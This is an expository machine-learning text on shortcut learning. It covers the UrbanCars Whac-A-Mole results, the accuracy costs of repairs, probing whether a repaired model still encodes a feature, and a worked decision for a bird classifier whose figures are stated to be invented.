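Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so it can't show how removing one shortcut affects a model's reliance on others. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study this. The task is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each picture also has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore fail to match in only 0.25% of the 8,000 training images.

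They trained networks with group DRO, using labels for one shortcut or both. The table converts the gaps they reported into accuracies. The first column weights the groups by their frequency in training.

| Training | Average, as in training | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
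| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

When the repair used only background labels, accuracy rose by 9.5 points on images where only the background was mismatched but fell by 17.3 points on images where only the co-occurring object was. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) alone would not show this drop, because it mostly reflects images where both shortcuts are wrong, and accuracy on those improved.

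JTT had the same problem, and which shortcut got worse depended on how long the first network was trained. After one epoch, that network relied mostly on the background, so upweighting the examples it got wrong reduced the background gap and widened the object gap. Training it for two epochs had the opposite effect.

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. According to the appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the test set has 500 images, so each of the last three columns is based on about 125. The 17-point fall is well beyond chance, but the paper also counts a 2.4-point widening of the object gap with DFR as a Whac-A-Mole effect, and 2.4 points is about three images. On ImageNet, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points before a texture repair and by 36 points after it. This six-point difference is also three images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

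Alavi's newer theory explains how accuracy can fall without any increase in reliance on the remaining shortcut. In a simple linear model, each feature raises the score for the right label when it matches the label and lowers it otherwise. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 4 and the object 3.

| Mismatched | Score before the repair | Score after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
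| Background | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Object | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Pictures with only the object mismatched go from right to wrong after the repair because the background no longer outweighs the object. Changing the object moves the score by 6 both before and afterward, but on pictures with a matching background it changes the answer only after the repair. Accuracy and flip rates alone can't distinguish this unchanged reliance on the object from a real increase, so Li and colleagues' results don't show which happened in UrbanCars.

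The theory also predicts that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, and this has mostly held for deep networks. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and trained on images in which the background, the watermark or both varied at random.

| Shortcut removed | Only watermark mismatched | Only background mismatched | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
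| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The losses were larger in the cat and dog pictures, where the animal was harder to recognise. With four shortcuts, removing one that matched the label lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average if a mismatched shortcut remained. Removing four of eight shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the remaining shortcuts were mismatched.

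An evaluation should list every known shortcut and report results for each combination of them separately. Li and colleagues also had some success training a separate readout for each kind of edited image and combining the outputs. On UrbanCars, this left gaps of 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, with 96.7% average accuracy.

### What a repair can cost

A spurious feature can contain real information about the label, so ignoring it may lower accuracy where the correlation still holds. Suppose a bird's appearance gives the right answer 90% of the time and its background 95% of the time. A model that uses only appearance scores 5 points lower on this data than one that uses only the background. It scores higher only where the background gives the right answer less than 90% of the time.

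On CheXpert, MARLA raised WGA by 34 points, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%. Such a loss is not inevitable, since MARLA raised WGA by 25 points on CelebA and left average accuracy almost unchanged (95.0% before, 95.2% after). The loss also depends on the repair method. On UrbanCars, discarding data until all eight groups were equally large left about 80 of the 8,000 training images, and average accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. A loss in average accuracy is hardest to justify when the correlation was only moderate, because a repair may then bring little benefit, as with the altered handwritten digits.

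The gap can also shrink while accuracy gets worse. In the UrbanCars table, group DRO with both labels reduced the gap for images with a mismatched background from 15.3 to 10.9 points. Accuracy on those images fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, and the gap shrank only because average accuracy fell further.

Repairs can remove useful features along with spurious ones. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that penalties meant to suppress shortcuts sometimes suppress causal features too. Swapping the bird while keeping the background tests for this damage directly. After a good repair, the model's answer should change with the bird more often than it did before.

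Harm to groups that nobody listed is harder to detect, and Gourabathina and colleagues show (Proposition 3.3) that group DRO can cause it. Breaking the results down by attributes that played no part in the repair, such as age, hospital or camera, can help detect it. So can looking through the examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If many of them share some property, they may form a group that should have been on the list.

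### When to leave the feature encoded

Whether a repaired model still encodes the background depends on how one looks for it. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring:

1. Reuse the original concept direction.
2. Train a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Train a nonlinear probe there.
4. Probe a different layer.
5. Have a separate model examine the input or output.

If the original direction fails but a new linear probe succeeds, the model now encodes the feature in a different direction. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the feature is still present in a form that later layers may be able to use. The fifth level can show that the background is visible in the picture, but not that the repaired model encodes it.

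For most models, it is better to leave the feature encoded but unused, in case another task or a monitor needs it. For example, a chatbot can't refuse harmful requests unless it recognises them. After Fel and colleagues penalised reliance on sycophancy in OLMo 3, the AUC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. A monitor that used the original direction would therefore still work after refitting.

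When a model's representation encodes the background, people can also use it to check groups without labelling every image. Octadion and colleagues used a probe to infer the background, then set a separate threshold for each group's prediction sets. In 30 of 34 comparisons, the share of the worst group's sets that contained the right label was within 2 percentage points of the share obtained with the true groups. Removing up to 20 background directions from the representation changed that share by at most 2.2 points, so it would have brought little benefit.

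Erasing a feature makes more sense when it is private, or when other people will train their own readouts on the representation and might use the feature. Even in other cases, later fine-tuning can teach the model to use a feature that is still encoded again, so the matched-pair test needs repeating after every update.

### A worked decision

Suppose a team has repaired a bird classifier by penalising its reliance on the background. In the training data, 95% of backgrounds matched the bird, and some waterbird photographs had a watermark. The team tests the original and repaired models on the same 800 new birds, half of them waterbirds, with each bird pasted onto both land and water. The repaired model must be at least 85% accurate for every combination of bird type and background, with or without a watermark. On data like the training set, its accuracy may fall by at most 3 percentage points.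 Swapping the background may change at most 10% of its answers.

All the numbers below are invented. The images have no watermark unless the row mentions one.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy if 95% of backgrounds match | 96.7% | 94.3% |
| Waterbirds on land, the worst of the four basic groups | 62% | 88% |
| The same group, range over five seeds | 58–65% | 84–90% |
| Answers that change with the background | 28% | 6% |
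| The same, on kinds of background not used in the repair | 27% | 8% |
| Answers that change when the bird is swapped | 71% | 86% |
| New linear probe for the background, AUC | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Landbirds on land, watermark added | 94% | 82% |
| Landbirds on water, watermark added | 60% | 76% |
| Average change in logit from adding the watermark | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The repair lowers average accuracy by 2.4 points, which is within the limit. The team calculates from the accuracies of all four basic groups that the repaired model is more accurate than the original whenever fewer than about 84% of backgrounds match. Backgrounds match in about 70% of users' photographs, so the trade is worthwhile.

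Each group has 400 birds, so the standard error for waterbirds on land is 1.6 points after the repair, and the 26-point gain is much too large to be chance. The repair worked with most seeds, but one run fell just short of 85%, so the team will have to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model.

Changing the background now has little effect on the model's answers, even when the new background is of an unfamiliar kind. When the bird changes, the answer changes to match it more often than before, so the repair has not reduced the model's reliance on the core feature.

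The probe shows that the model still encodes the background. This is no reason to reject the model, because the matched pairs show that it hardly uses the background.

For landbird images with a watermark, accuracy fell by 12 points on land backgrounds and rose by 16 points on water backgrounds. Both accuracies are now below 85%. The watermark changes the logit by the same amount as before, so the model probably hasn't come to rely on it more. Before the repair, the land background outweighed the watermark's effect.

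The team rejects this version but keeps the background penalty. It adds a penalty for the watermark, retrains the model and repeats every check on new birds, because it has now used these 800 to make a decision. If the classifier received pictures only from the team's own cameras, which add no watermark, the team could accept this version.
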